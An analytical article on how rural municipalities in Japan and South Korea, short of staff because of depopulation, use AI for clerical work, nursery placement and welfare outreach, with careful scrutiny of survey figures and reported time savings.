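# AI in the Town Halls of Depopulating Japan and South Korea

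## Why are town halls in rural Japan and South Korea short of staff?

Japan and South Korea have some of the lowest birth rates in the world, and in both countries young people keep leaving the countryside for the big cities. Rural local governments still have to register births, collect taxes, assess old people for care and supply water, but they have fewer people to hire. Many of these governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of that work. Whether AI could do much of it, and whether it would also gain any power to make decisions, depends on what these town halls do and which kinds of staff they lack.

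A municipality is the lowest tier of elected local government. In Japan it is a city, town or village, and in South Korea a city, county or autonomous district. Japan has 1,741 municipalities, including the 23 wards of central Tokyo, for about 124 million people, while South Korea has 226 for about 51 million. The average South Korean municipality has roughly three times as many residents as the average Japanese one. A rural Korean county of 30,000 people would be a fair-sized town in Japan, where some villages of a few hundred people run their own town halls.

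Japanese law gives a small village most of the jobs it gives a city. *AIの利活用を含む自治体DXについて* (Ishikawa 石川, 2026), a set of slides from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), which oversees local government, lists twenty tasks for which municipalities must move to standardised software. They include the resident register, the electoral roll, property tax, school enrolment, child allowances, disability support and long-term care insurance. Municipalities are also responsible for roads, water pipes, school buildings and the control of wild boar. South Korean municipalities do comparable work, much of it through branch offices in towns and neighbourhoods.

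### Who decides in a town hall

In both countries, residents separately elect a mayor (or county or village head) and an assembly, which votes on local ordinances and the budget. The mayor proposes the budget, runs the administration and has the power to make most individual decisions. Municipalities recruit career officials mainly through competitive examinations. The officials prepare these decisions and issue them in the mayor's name, for example when a clerk approves a child allowance.

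This arrangement already separates formal authority from effective control. Formal authority is the legal power to make binding decisions, held by a body such as the mayor's office or the assembly. Effective control is actual influence over what is decided, whoever holds formal authority.

Nagano Prefecture carries out work on reorganising the small waterworks of Tenryu, a mountain village, under an arrangement that Japanese law calls substitute execution. According to the Jichi Sogo Center (自治総合センター) in *２１世紀地方自治制度についての調査研究会報告書* (2026), the municipality that asked for help keeps power and responsibility under such an arrangement. The municipality's own standards apply, and its assembly can still oversee the work indirectly. Tenryu therefore has formal control over every decision, but if nobody in the village office could judge an engineer's proposal, the prefecture would in practice make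 the choices inside it. Much the same problem would arise if software took the prefecture's place.

### Japan's shrinking pool of recruits

Japan's population peaked at 128 million in 2008, and official projections put it at about 105 million in 2050. The ministry's *持続可能な地方行財政のあり方に関する研究会 報告書* (2025), a study group's report on keeping local government sustainable, projects from those figures that more than 40% of municipalities will have under 10,000 residents by 2050. At the start of 2024, 532 of the 1,741 municipalities (31%) had 10,000 or fewer, according to Ishikawa's slides.

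The projection officials repeat most often is about recruitment. The largest age group in Japan's town halls is now people born in the second baby boom of the early 1970s, when the country had more than two million births a year. They will retire by about 2040, and the study group wrote that the cohort then in its early twenties is about a third as large.

The figure of a third fits the mid-2040s better than 2040. Ishikawa compares 2.1 million births in 1973 with 730,000 in 2023, which gives 35%, but a child born in 2023 turns 20 in 2043. People who will be 23 in 2040 were born in 2017, when Japan had about 950,000 births, or about 45% of the 1973 number. This gives municipalities a few more years at most, because births have kept falling. They fell to 690,000 in 2024, a level that forecasters in 2017 had not expected until about 2046.

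Neither fraction is a forecast of staff numbers, because a town hall can hire a larger share of a smaller cohort, recruit people in mid-career, or keep older staff on. But it would be competing for workers with care homes, builders and bus companies, which are also short of people.

For now the shortage is worst among specialists. The study group named engineers, public health nurses and people with digital skills, and noted that 60% of Japan's IT engineers are in the Tokyo area. One member of the Jichi Sogo Center's panel of academics was shocked to learn that some municipalities have no technical staff at all. Without an engineer, general clerks write the specifications for road repairs, and in some places they cannot tell whether a specification is sound.

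Digital staff matter most for AI because they would have to choose a system, run it and notice when it goes wrong. Ishikawa counts 189 municipalities with one digital officer or none. All of them have 50,000 residents or fewer, and 145 have 10,000 or fewer.

Meanwhile, the work has grown. The number of people certified as needing long-term care rose from 2.56 million in March 2001 to 6.94 million in March 2023, and a municipality has to assess each applicant, usually by sending someone to the person's home. The ministry's study group expects 75% of Japan's bridges to be at least 50 years old by 2040, up from 30% in 2020. Laws that took effect from 2019 onward have added plans for food waste, plastic recycling, children and dementia. Staff have to write these plans even in a village of 2,000 people, though each may need only a few pages.

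The strain is somewhat worse in small municipalities. In November 2024 the Recruit Works Institute (リクルートワークス研究所) surveyed 3,096 municipal employees for *基礎自治体職員業務実態調査 集計結果*. In municipalities with under 20,000 residents, 60% said their workload had grown over the previous two years, compared with 54% in cities of a million or more. The gap between occupations was much wider, with 74% of welfare staff reporting an increase. Employees in towns of 50,000 to 100,000 were more pessimistic about meeting residents' expectations in 2030 than those in the smallest municipalities or any other size group. The sample came from an online panel and included only 57 people who worked for villages, so it reveals little about the smallest offices. Still, it suggests that overwork is widespread in Japanese local government, and that small municipalities are especially vulnerable because they have so few people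 to share the work.

### The "disappearing" municipalities and the half-staff town hall

Two lists have shaped how Japanese people talk about depopulation. In 2014 the Japan Policy Council, a private group, named 896 municipalities, about half the total, as places that might disappear. A Korean summary of Japanese policy, *일본 지방소멸 대응 지방자치단체 성공사례*, gives the criterion as a projected fall of at least half in the number of women aged 20 to 39 between 2010 and 2040. The council estimated that such a place would have about 20% of its young women left after 70 years and 10% after 100, which is the result if the number halves every 30 years (0.5^(70/30) ≈ 0.20 and 0.5^(100/30) ≈ 0.10).

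In April 2024 another private panel, the Population Strategy Council, repeated the analysis for 2020 to 2050 and found that 744 of 1,729 municipalities may disappear. Miyazaki Prefecture's summary (宮崎県), *人口戦略会議による「消滅可能性自治体」等の公表について*, shows that 239 places left the list and 99 joined it. Jiji Press (2024), in *744 Japanese Municipalities May Disappear*, attributed the lower total to a growing foreign population. The share of municipalities listed varies widely by prefecture. In Akita, in the north, NLI Research Institute (2024) counted 24 of 25.

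A member of the panel, writing in The Japan Times (2024), called the 744 municipalities "likely to vanish", which is a stronger claim than the criterion supports. The criterion concerns one age group of one sex, and a municipality does not dissolve when that group halves. Bangkok Post's *Hundreds of Japanese towns at risk of disappearing* described the listed places as those whose governments would struggle to operate. That is closer to what the criterion supports, but the panel did not measure it either, because its test does not include staff numbers, budgets or vacancies. Adachi (安達) tested the 744 against nine other indicators and found that about 30% of them had some success in slowing their decline, by attracting foreigners, drawing people in their thirties back home or supporting families.

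Imai (今井, 2018), in *自治体戦略2040構想研究会報告について*, traces the idea of a town hall with half the staff to a study group that the internal affairs minister, Noda Seiko, announced in September 2017. The group's second report, the ministry's *自治体戦略２０４０構想研究会 第二次報告* (2018), appeared the following July.

That report set a design goal, though people often cite it as a prediction that AI will halve the municipal workforce. The group wrote that municipalities should build systems that let them perform their proper functions even with half the staff they used to have. AI and robotics would take all the clerical work they can process, and officials would keep the work that only they can do, such as planning and direct services to residents. The group based the figure of half on births, which numbered 950,000 in 2017, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 million a year in the baby boom. It then worked backward from the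 workforce this implied for 2040 to what a town hall would have to look like. The figure therefore reflects the supply of young workers and is not evidence that machines can do the other half of the job.

The group also looked at municipalities where halving the staff would make little sense. It expected 28 municipalities to have fewer than 500 residents by 2040, compared with seven before the mergers of the 2000s, and doubted that such places could find enough workers to keep a town hall open.

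The report was conservative about authority, at least in its wording, and assumed that municipalities would keep deciding the quality and level of their services while sharing standardised systems. Critics did not believe that municipalities would keep this control once they shared systems. The group had described local administration as an "operating system" on which ministries' policies would run as "applications". *地域活性化と自治体戦略2040構想* (榊原, 2019), a law professor's reply, objected that this language seemed to abandon the idea of local self-government altogether. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations had issued its own opinion in October 2018, on grounds of human rights and local autonomy. The government's advisory council on local government still took up the report, and its deliberations led to the 2021 law that obliges municipalities to use standardised software.

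### South Korea's declining counties

South Korea has an official list with money attached. On 19 October 2021 the government designated 89 cities, counties and districts as population-decline areas, which is 39% of its municipalities. Kim and Lee (김 and 이, 2024), in *인구감소지역·관심지역 구분 및 행재정적 지원 확대 방안*, describe how it chose them. Officials score each place on an index with eight components:

- average annual population change
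- population density
- net migration of young adults
- daytime population
- the share of older people
- the share of children
- the crude birth rate
- fiscal self-reliance, meaning how far a municipality pays its own way

In February 2022 the government added 18 "areas of interest", the places with the next-highest scores. They get a smaller share of the fund for regions at risk of extinction and do not receive the special legal treatment that a 2022 act gives the original 89.

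A cruder measure also circulates in South Korea. The extinction-risk index divides the number of women aged 20 to 39 by the number of people aged 65 and over. Analysts usually call a place at risk below 0.5 and at high risk below 0.2. Take an invented county of 30,000 people, with 1,800 women in their twenties and thirties and 12,000 residents over 65:

1,800 ÷ 12,000 = 0.15

The county is at high risk. If 600 young women moved in, the index would rise to 0.20 (2,400 ÷ 12,000). It would also rise to 0.20 (1,800 ÷ 9,000) if nobody came and the number of older residents fell by 3,000, even though the county would have lost a tenth of its people. Neither the index nor the Japanese lists measure staffing, and one cannot be converted into the other, because the index describes an age structure on one date and the lists project a change over thirty years.

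South Korea's staffing figures depart from the Japanese pattern. Herald Business (2026) reports that the country had 313,924 local officials at the end of 2025, including those in provinces and large cities. That was 1,281 fewer than a year earlier, a drop of 0.4%. *28,122 Local Public Officials to Be Hired This Year* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that the government plans to hire 28,122 new officials in 2026, 10,457 more than the year before.

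On these numbers total headcount does not look like the heart of the problem. Several other things do.

One reason is that more officials are on leave. At the end of 2025, 33,948 local officials were on leave, 2,818 more than a year earlier, and 71.5% of them were on parental leave. The interior ministry blamed the fall in headcount on this rise, which implies that its count excludes people on leave. If so, the total number of local government employees, including those on leave, grew by about 1,500. A big city can cover for an absent official more easily than a county office where one person handles a whole field.

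Departures are another cause. Herald Business gives no figure for resignations, but other figures allow a rough estimate of how many people left. Local governments took on 16,243 people in 2025. The 2026 plan implies 17,665, presumably because it counts planned recruitment while the personnel statistics count appointments. Headcount still fell by 1,281, so between 14,700 and 17,500 people must have left, depending on how one treats leave. Only 4,550 are due to reach retirement age in 2026. Unless 2025 was very different, most of those who left resigned, retired early or came to the end of a contract. Mandatory retirements will then double, to 9,273 in 2028.

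Duties have grown as well. Jang Heonbeom, an interior ministry official, told reporters that staffing levels had been frozen for three years while demand for services rose, and that the 2026 plan brings them closer to actual need. Much of the new hiring is for integrated care, suicide prevention, disaster control rooms and welfare work in neighbourhood offices. The plan includes 1,372 nursing officers and 3,603 social welfare officers. The social welfare officers make up about 13% of the intake, compared with 10% of the existing general-service workforce.

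None of this is specifically rural, and regional hiring plans in South Korea show little sign of a rural pattern. North Gyeongsang, a largely rural province, plans to hire 2,316 people, equal to 9.5% of its local officials. The figure is 10.4% in Gyeonggi, the populous province around Seoul, and 7.5% in Seoul. If rural governments were losing staff much faster than urban ones, one might expect a wider gap. But these plans count the posts a government intends to fill, and a rural county that advertises for a nurse or a civil engineer may get no applicants.

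Settling the question would require figures on vacancies, resignations and leave for each county, by type of post. Herald Business reports staff totals by province and for the five largest city workforces, the largest being Changwon's at 4,076. These totals would not show whether a county had two unfilled nursing posts and its only engineer on leave.

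## Which office tasks does AI do, and where?

Most of the AI in Japanese and South Korean town halls does clerical work. It transcribes meetings, reads forms, sorts applications and drafts letters. These systems work in different ways, which affects how officials can check them.

### Placing children, finding leaks and summarising meetings

Rule-based AI applies rules that people wrote. Saitama, a large city north of Tokyo, uses it to assign children to nurseries. In an invented example, nurseries A and B each have one free place, and the city's criteria rank three families in the order Sato, Mori, Abe. The Satos and the Moris both want A and would accept B, while the Abes want only B. The software gives the Satos the place at A and the Moris the place at B, which leaves the Abes without one. With several thousand children, one changed placement can displace many others. Ishikawa reports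 that Saitama's staff used to spend about 1,500 hours on the selection, and that the software finishes it in tens of minutes. If parents complain, an official can trace the result back through the rules.

In machine learning, software finds patterns in examples that people supply. Toyota, a city in central Japan, used it to look for leaking water pipes. A satellite sends electromagnetic waves to the ground and records the reflections. The system had learned from earlier data how reflections from tap water differ from those of rain and other natural water, and it marked the areas where a leak was likely. The city had planned to spread the survey over five years, but it took about seven months and found more than three times as many leaks as earlier surveys. No one wrote rules for recognizing a leak in the satellite data, so checking a result means examining the pipe.

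Generative AI produces text or other content on request. A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing which words tend to follow which, and builds its answer piece by piece. Tobetsu, a town in Hokkaido, uses one to summarise meetings. Ordinary speech recognition transcribes the recording, and the language model condenses the transcript. The summary can read well but omit an objection or attribute it to the wrong person. Someone who attended the meeting could catch the mistake, but couldn't trace it to a specific rule in the software.

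### Answering from the town's own files

A general-purpose model has seen plenty of text about Japanese law and very little about rubbish collection in Tobetsu. Some municipalities therefore connect the model to their own documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It works roughly as follows:

1. Software cuts the manuals, ordinances and minutes into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
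2. When an official types a question, the software converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers lie closest.
3. It sends the question and those passages to the model together.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages, ideally with a reference to the document.

If the town raises its nursery fees, staff replace one document and do not have to retrain the model. Sanyo-Onoda, a city in western Japan, has run such a system since October 2023 on the closed network that links Japanese local governments. The system draws on the city's ordinances, assembly minutes and newsletters.

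The answer will be wrong if the manual is out of date or the search picks the wrong passage, and it may sound just as confident as a correct one. The documents also have to exist in a usable form. *공공 AX 기반 행정 혁신 전략* (신, 2026), a briefing from a city-owned corporation in Gwacheon, near Seoul, describes working files at South Korea's local public corporations as scattered across individual employees' computers. A small town hall where one person has handled a field for twenty years may have no manual at all, though it would need one most when that person retires.

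### Who has AI in Japan

By 31 October 2025, every prefecture in Japan and all 20 designated cities, which are big cities with some of the powers of a prefecture, had introduced generative AI, according to the internal affairs ministry's (総務省) *自治体における生成AI導入状況（令和７年度）* (2026). Of the other 1,721 municipalities, 785 (45.6%) had done so, up from 29.9% ten months earlier, according to the ministry's *自治体における生成AI導入状況* (2025). All 1,788 local governments answered the latest survey, so its figures have no sampling error.

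The ministry counts a product as adopted only if the municipality uses it under an office-wide policy, so a clerk trying a free chatbot alone does not count. The ministry also describes about 88% of ordinary municipalities as working toward generative AI, but that figure includes 256 that were only considering it, in some cases just within the section in charge.

A companion survey, the ministry's *自治体におけるAI・RPA活用促進（令和７年度）* (2026), covers older kinds of AI and robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats a person's clicks and typing. It found that 1,322 local governments had at least one of older AI, RPA and generative AI, including 513 that had all three. The other 466 had none in regular use, though some were running trials. Every prefecture and designated city has generative AI, so these 466 must all be ordinary municipalities, and they make up 27% of that group.

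The distinction between generative and non-generative AI is loose. In 2024, Yamagata Prefecture told the ministry that it used one non-generative AI product, for transcription. In 2025, it said it neither used nor planned to use non-generative AI, because it now listed the same product as generative. The ministry guesses that the maker had added automatic summaries.

### What officials use it for

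The most common use of generative AI is drafting greetings, such as a mayor's speech at a ceremony, with 1,292 reported cases. Summaries of meetings come next (1,131), followed by draft answers to questions that assembly members might ask (1,085), emails (1,052) and project proposals (997). Less common uses include replies to residents' questions (848), small programs such as spreadsheet macros (799), translation (669) and data analysis (560).

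These figures count cases, not municipalities. Only 1,244 local governments answered this part of the survey, but greetings alone account for more cases than that, presumably because some governments reported more than one product. The counts also include trials and planned use. They give a fair idea of which tasks are popular, but they can't be converted into percentages of town halls.

Ishikawa remarks that most of these uses are generic. Restrictions on data help to explain why, since staff can draft a festival speech, for example, without using residents' records. Of the local governments with written guidelines for generative AI, 654 let staff enter information from the least sensitive class. The survey lists two more sensitive classes separately, and only 59 governments allow one and 49 the other. One of these two classes covers residents' details in online applications.

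Few systems use local documents. Municipalities reported 1,353 cases of generative AI without customisation and 390 with some. In 329 of the customised cases, the system retrieves material from outside sources, most often manuals, assembly minutes and laws.

Drafting specifications, the documents that set out what a contractor must build or supply, is a less common use, with 636 cases, but it matters more in places that have lost their specialists. In a town without an engineer, a model could help a clerk produce a more complete specification for road work, but it could not give the clerk the knowledge to judge whether the specification suits the road.

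The older tools also do clerical work. Speech recognition is the most common, with 967 cases, followed by character recognition, which turns paper forms into data, with 629. Chatbot use has declined slightly, and some municipalities told the ministry that they had replaced their chatbots with generative AI.

### The offices with one digital officer

Of the 189 municipalities with one digital officer or none, nine have none. The 189 include 27% of all municipalities with 10,000 residents or fewer, and 6% of those with between 10,000 and 50,000. Where a town hall has no digital department, Ishikawa's figures include whoever does the digital work, so the one officer may be a general clerk with other duties.

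That person already has a long list of jobs. Besides the move to standardised software, a law in force since April 2026 requires every municipality to have a cybersecurity policy, and an order that takes effect in July 2027 adds detailed measures. Most municipalities are also due to start accepting payments through a national QR code by April 2028. Introducing AI also means checking what happens to the data, setting rules for staff and training them.

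The ministry's survey found the same problem. Local governments could name up to three obstacles to adopting non-generative AI, and the most common was a lack of people to work on it (826), ahead of cost (642) and unclear benefits (571). For RPA, 1,026 named a lack of people. For generative AI, the most common obstacle was doubt about accuracy, followed by a lack of people. An off-the-shelf chatbot takes less work to set up than a system that has to operate the tax software, so generative AI may spread through small offices more easily than the earlier tools did.

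Do the neediest places actually have less AI? The published results do not break adoption down by population. The ordinary municipalities form one group, in which a village of a few hundred people counts the same as Nerima, a Tokyo ward with 746,000. Still, Ishikawa's figures on population make it possible to set a lower limit. Apart from the designated cities, 497 municipalities have more than 50,000 residents. Even if every one of them had generative AI, some of the 785 adopters would have to be smaller:

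785 − 497 = 288

At least 288 of the 1,224 municipalities with 50,000 residents or fewer therefore had it, or 24%. At least 62% had some form of AI or RPA, because no more than 466 had nothing. The population figures date from January 2024, so a few places may have changed group. For municipalities of 10,000 or fewer, this method gives no useful minimum. Adoption is higher in the designated cities than in ordinary municipalities, so it is probably lower still in the smallest ones, but the size of the gap is unknown.

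Surveying the smallest offices directly is also difficult. In 2026, a study group at 地方自治総合研究所, a research institute for local government, sent a questionnaire about administrative burdens to 290 small municipalities and received 60 replies, at least one of which said that such questionnaires are a burden.

### How much time does it save?

The ministry publishes examples of time saved, with the population of each place. These come from both surveys:

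| Residents | Task | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| 38,000 (Tokai) | Several data-entry jobs, by RPA | 1,887 hours a year |
| 39,000 (Nagayo) | Minutes of meetings | 5,770 hours a year (58%) |
| 39,000 (Sagae) | Matching tax payments to accounts | 1,200 hours a year (60%) |
| 51,000 | Greetings, emails and similar drafting | 139 hours a month (73%) |
| 94,000 | Writing macros | about 4,250 hours in total, expected |
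| 303,000 (Iwaki) | Nursery placement | 680 hours a year (80%) |

The ministry chose its generative AI examples partly because the savings were large, so they show the more successful cases rather than the average. The municipalities reported the figures themselves, and nobody compared them with similar offices that didn't use the software. For the older tools, the annual totals combine actual results up to October 2025 with estimates for the following five months. The summary of the ministry's report also misstates the saving for the town of 51,000 as 51 hours a month, when drafting time fell from 190 hours to 51, a saving of 139.

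The largest figure in the table is Nagayo's saving of 5,770 hours a year on meeting minutes. If that is 57.7% of the original work, the town used to spend exactly 10,000 hours a year on minutes. Assuming that a full-time official works about 1,900 hours a year, that is the work of more than five full-time staff in a town of 39,000. This could be true if the total includes every department's meetings, but the round number looks like an estimate, and any error in it would also affect the calculated saving.

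Komae, a city of 82,000 in western Tokyo, introduced automatic phone calls to people who had not filed or paid their local taxes. The city reported saving 12,700 hours a year and said it could now call people it previously had no time to call. If the 12,700 hours include those extra calls, part of the reported saving is time that staff never spent.

Transcribing a two-hour meeting by hand is slow, so software that produces a decent first draft saves time. It is unclear how much of that saving remains after someone has checked the draft, and how much a small office would gain. The ministry writes that AI brings benefits regardless of population, but the smallest municipality among its published examples has 36,000 residents, while nearly a third of Japan's municipalities have 10,000 or fewer.

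If the time saved on drafting scaled with population, a village of 3,000 would save about eight hours a month (139 × 3,000 ÷ 51,000). The real figure could be higher, since even a tiny village has to produce assembly minutes. But the hours would probably be spread in small amounts across several employees, which makes them hard to turn into a staff position.

Neither report gives an example of a municipality that cut posts because of AI. When the ministry asked local governments what they did with the time that generative AI saved, the most common answers were improving internal processes (637 cases) and spending more time on residents (622), and 440 cases mentioned more leave or less overtime. The published categories do not include cutting posts, so a town that had done so might have been counted under "other" (23) or under reviews of organisation and rules (113). The effect might not look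 like a cut in a depopulating municipality, which may stop advertising a job that has repeatedly drawn no applicants.

### What South Korean municipalities plan to do with AI

*AI Adoption and Its Characteristics in Korean Local Administration* (Lee and Eom, 2026) draws on the innovation plans that South Korean municipalities submit to the interior ministry each year. Lee and Eom collected 475 published plans from 2020 to 2025 (none were available for 2022) and identified 977 projects that mentioned AI. They then used topic modelling, in which software converts each project description into numbers that represent its meaning, groups similar descriptions and lists the typical words of each group. The researchers named the resulting 15 topics and arranged them in five clusters. Only 39 projects fitted no topic.

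The number of AI projects in the plans rose from 15 in 2020 to 444 in 2025, partly because more municipalities published plans. The number of AI projects per plan also rose, from about 0.6 to 3.4.

The mix differs between the 89 official population-decline areas and the municipalities without any such designation. These shares come from Lee and Eom's project counts:

| Cluster | Population-decline areas | Undesignated municipalities |
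|---|---|---|
| Care for older people, digital education, job-seeking, health industry | 50% | 46% |
| Staff training in generative AI, data systems | 34% | 26% |
| Cameras, disaster management, forest fires | 7% | 12% |
| Residents' enquiries, libraries | 5% | 7% |
| Recycling, traffic signals, smart cities, roads | 4% | 9% |

Care for older people, including the prevention of lonely deaths, is the largest topic everywhere. It accounts for 43.5% of projects in population-decline areas, 40.8% in counties and 30.9% in undesignated municipalities. Only one of the 262 projects in population-decline areas offers help for job-seekers, such as practice interviews with AI. Training staff to use generative AI makes up 23% of projects in these areas, so a good part of their AI work is still preparation.

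Lee and Eom conclude that regional differences come more from administrative capacity than from technology. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not measure capacity, and an older population alone could explain much of the emphasis on care. They studied plans, which do not show whether a project received money or lasted. They also warn that municipalities that publish plans may be more eager to innovate than the rest.

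Population-decline areas had about 2.9 AI projects each over the whole period, compared with 5.1 in undesignated municipalities. This looks like the Japanese mismatch between need and adoption, but here too some of the gap may come from which municipalities published their plans. Lee and Eom found no AI projects for 36 municipalities.

Park (2026), in *The Multilevel Effects of Organizational and Individual Readiness*, surveyed 194 municipal officials in September 2025. They rated the actual use of generative AI for twelve tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Staff training scored highest (5.14), followed by documents and reports (5.02), and residents' enquiries scored lowest (4.56). The order resembles the pattern in Japan, where AI is used more for internal paperwork than for contact with the public, although the gap is only about half a point. The sample is a bigger weakness, because more than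 half of the respondents were IT staff and only 29 worked in municipalities with fewer than 100,000 people, a group that includes most counties.

Park also tested whether use depends more on the organisation's preparation, such as strategy, rules and equipment, or on the knowledge and attitudes of its staff. The paper concludes that the organisation's preparation matters more for current use, but the coefficient for staff knowledge and attitudes is larger in all four groups of tasks, for instance 0.48 against 0.40 for internal paperwork. The paper does not resolve this contradiction.

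The South Korean government has also built a shared AI platform so that public bodies do not each have to buy their own computers and models. It offers about 30 generative models and ten shared databases for retrieval, according to 신, who recommends it to small public corporations that could not afford such a system themselves. It is unclear how widely counties use the platform. 신 cites an AI adoption rate of 82.4% for provinces and metropolitan cities, but gives neither a rate for counties nor the number of counties on the platform. A county that joined would get searchable national laws, administrative rules and standard manuals, but its staff would still have to add the county's own ordinances and records.

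## How does AI take part in welfare decisions?

Using AI in welfare work is riskier than using it to write festival speeches, because welfare work ends in decisions about people. Governments in Japan and South Korea have tried using AI to help decide which nursery a child attends, whom a social worker visits, and whether a child can safely stay at home. How much of the decision they have left to officials varies widely.

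### Sharing out nursery places

Licensed nurseries in a Japanese city charge similar fees based on household income, so price does not determine who gets a place. Parents apply to the municipality, rank the nurseries they want and receive a priority score for each child. According to *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025), the child with the highest score usually gets the family's first choice, and each child after that, in order of score, gets the family's highest-ranked nursery that still has room. Places are allocated separately for each age.

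Siblings make this hard, because what a family wants for one child depends on where the other goes. If every child applied alone, a clerk with a sorted list could do it quickly.

In Saitama, 20 to 30 officials used to spend a total of 1,500 hours placing nearly 8,000 children in 311 nurseries by hand. Fujitsu (2017), which developed matching software with Kyushu University, reported that the software assigned the places in seconds using the city's anonymised data. The internal affairs ministry (総務省) reports a time of tens of minutes, which may cover more of the process.

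An invented example shows how such software works. Nurseries A and B have two open places each. Aoi and Riku are siblings, while Yui and Ren are applying alone. Every family prefers A to B, but the siblings' parents would rather have both children at B than one at each. The city awards points for the parents' working hours. It adds three points for a child who already attends an unlicensed nursery, as Aoi does. Yui has 40 points, Aoi 37, Ren 36 and Riku 34.

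Assigning places one child at a time down the list would put Yui and Aoi at A and Ren and Riku at B, which would separate the siblings. If Aoi and Ren swapped places, the siblings would be together, Ren would get a first-choice place, and Yui would lose nothing.

The software looks for an arrangement that gives no family a justified complaint, which economists call a stable matching. Gunma University (群馬大学, 2019), where one of the developers worked, gives two examples of such complaints. One is that a child with a lower score got into the nursery a family listed first. The other is that a family's two children could both have had places at its third choice. A complaint is not justified if the place went to a child with higher priority.

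Both arrangements pass this test. The siblings' parents cannot insist on two places at B, because Ren outranks Riku there. When several arrangements pass, Fujitsu's software chooses the one that best suits the children with the highest priority. Yui gets A in both arrangements, and Aoi has the next-highest priority, so the siblings go to B together.

Now suppose that the city gives extra points to siblings who apply at the same time:

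| Extra points per sibling | Scores | Nursery A | Nursery B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yui 40, Aoi 37, Ren 36, Riku 34 | Yui, Ren | Aoi, Riku |
| 5 | Aoi 42, Yui 40, Riku 39, Ren 36 | Yui, Ren | Aoi, Riku |
| 7 | Aoi 44, Riku 41, Yui 40, Ren 36 | Aoi, Riku | Yui, Ren |

Five points don't change the result, because Yui still outranks Riku for A. With seven points, both siblings outrank Yui, who has to go to B. The software is the same in all three rows, and Yui loses the place at A because the city chose seven points instead of five.

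### Who chose what?

Koriyama, a city of about 328,000 in northeastern Japan, used to give no extra priority to siblings who applied for daycare together. In *Daycare Matching with Siblings*, Kuno, Moriwaki and Takenami (2026) simulated the results of different sibling bonuses, and the city used the simulations to set its priority points.

They estimated that having children at two nurseries burdens a family as much as 4.6 kilometres of extra commuting, on top of the actual detour. In their simulation of the reform, households applying for several children gained the equivalent of 1.2 kilometres on average, and those applying for a child without siblings lost 0.09. A much larger bonus would have raised average welfare further. It would have increased the share of households with simultaneous applications whose children were placed together from 76.6% to 85.2%, but the placement rate for children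 without siblings would have fallen from 77.1% to 75.6%. No algorithm can say whether that is a fair trade. Koriyama chose a smaller bonus than the one that maximised the average. (Two of the three researchers work for CyberAgent, which supplies the city's matching software, and the gains are estimates from a model of what families want.)

The city also chooses how to break ties. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* found that over 20% of scores in Koriyama and in Bunkyo, a ward of Tokyo, fell on a single value. Secondary rules decide the order of those children, and in Koriyama these include working hours and single parenthood.

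The company that writes the software also makes choices, which are harder to see. Koriyama's form lets parents rank up to ten nurseries for each child and tick whether siblings must attend the same one, and whether the parents would accept places for only some of their children. Parents who accept separate nurseries have no box to say whether they would still prefer two places at B to one at A and one at B. Unless they explain this in a free-text section, the software applies a rule based on how many of the children get places, whether they are together and how the parents ranked the nurseries. If Aoi's parents had ticked that separate nurseries were acceptable, a rule they had never seen might have determined whether their children stayed together.

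A bigger choice arises if every possible arrangement gives some family a justified complaint. This can happen in theory when siblings apply, although *Daycare Matching in Japan* (2022) found an arrangement without such complaints in every real data set tested. Fujitsu says its software produces an answer even when no arrangement satisfies all the rules. In such a year, the software would choose whose complaint to disregard, by a method officials may not know.

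An official can trace a placement back through the rules only if the town hall has them. *Strategic Waiting in Centralized Matching* (2023) reports that applicants can easily work out their scores from a table in the application guide. Koriyama publishes its scoring rules separately from the guide and does not explain in detail how the algorithm uses a family's ranking. Before 2025 the city used another company's software, and Kuno and colleagues could not obtain that software's detailed rules even with the city's cooperation.

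### Did the software place children better?

In *MICJET MISALIO子育てソリューションへのマッチング技術の適用とさいたま市様における実証実験* (2018), the Fujitsu engineers 宮崎, 春木 and colleagues compared the software with Saitama's previous method. The nurseries had 6,372 places, and 489 groups of siblings wanted to be placed together.

| | Earlier method | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Children placed | 5,203 | 5,299 |
| Sibling groups with every child placed | 242 | 466 |
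| Sibling groups placed together | 58 | 324 |

The same article that reports this apparently very large gain for siblings also quotes the city as saying that the software was as accurate as manual selection. These claims are hard to reconcile if the "earlier method" means the finished work of 20 to 30 people who spent days on sibling cases. The comparison may instead be with a simpler mechanical rule, in which case it is little evidence of how well the staff did.

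In Suginami, a ward of Tokyo, matching children to nursery places took staff about 600 hours, or 40% of the work on admissions, according to the ward's (杉並区) *保育所入所ＡＩ選考システムの導入について* (2020). AI software did the matching in about a minute. In a trial, its results were almost the same as the staff's, but it could not handle some applications from siblings and disabled children, so officials still handled those. The ward planned to run the software alongside its staff for one more round of admissions and compare the results before relying on it.

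Saitama, Koriyama and Suginami each have hundreds of thousands of residents, as does Iwaki, which also uses matching software. Miyawaka (宮若市), a much smaller city in Fukuoka Prefecture, proposed the same kind of system in *保育施設入所選考AI化事業* because selecting children for nurseries by hand could take more than ten days. The document describes a plan and gives only expected savings. The software is useful when families compete for places, so many depopulating municipalities would have little use for it. For example, a village with eight small children and one half-empty nursery can admit them all.

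### Finding people who have not asked for help

Welfare offices mostly wait for people to apply, and some who qualify never do. Systems that find people in trouble are especially useful in depopulating municipalities, where many residents are old and live alone.

Since 2015, South Korea's national government has used a system that combines data from public bodies and utilities, such as electricity cut-offs and unpaid health insurance premiums, to estimate which households are likely to be in difficulty. One sign alone proves little, since a person may miss a premium by mistake, but several together are more worrying. Local governments receive the names, and officials in town and neighbourhood offices phone or visit. Since 2024, some of the first calls have used an automated voice, and officials use people's answers about how they are coping to decide whom to contact themselves.

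The numbers of calls and referrals are easy to count, but they can mislead. Take an invented county with 10,000 households:

1. The software flags 200 households.
2. Of these, 140 answer the automated call, and 50 say that they are struggling.
3. Officials visit the 50 and find that 30 qualify for help.

The county could report a success rate of 60% (30 of the 50 households visited) or 15% (30 of the 200 flagged). Neither rate covers the 60 households that did not pick up, some of whom may be too ill or too ashamed to talk, or the 9,800 that the software never flagged. If 1% of those unflagged households needed help, that would be 98 households, more than three times as many as the system found. The county could estimate this number by visiting a random sample of unflagged households, but that would take staff time that the system is supposed to save.

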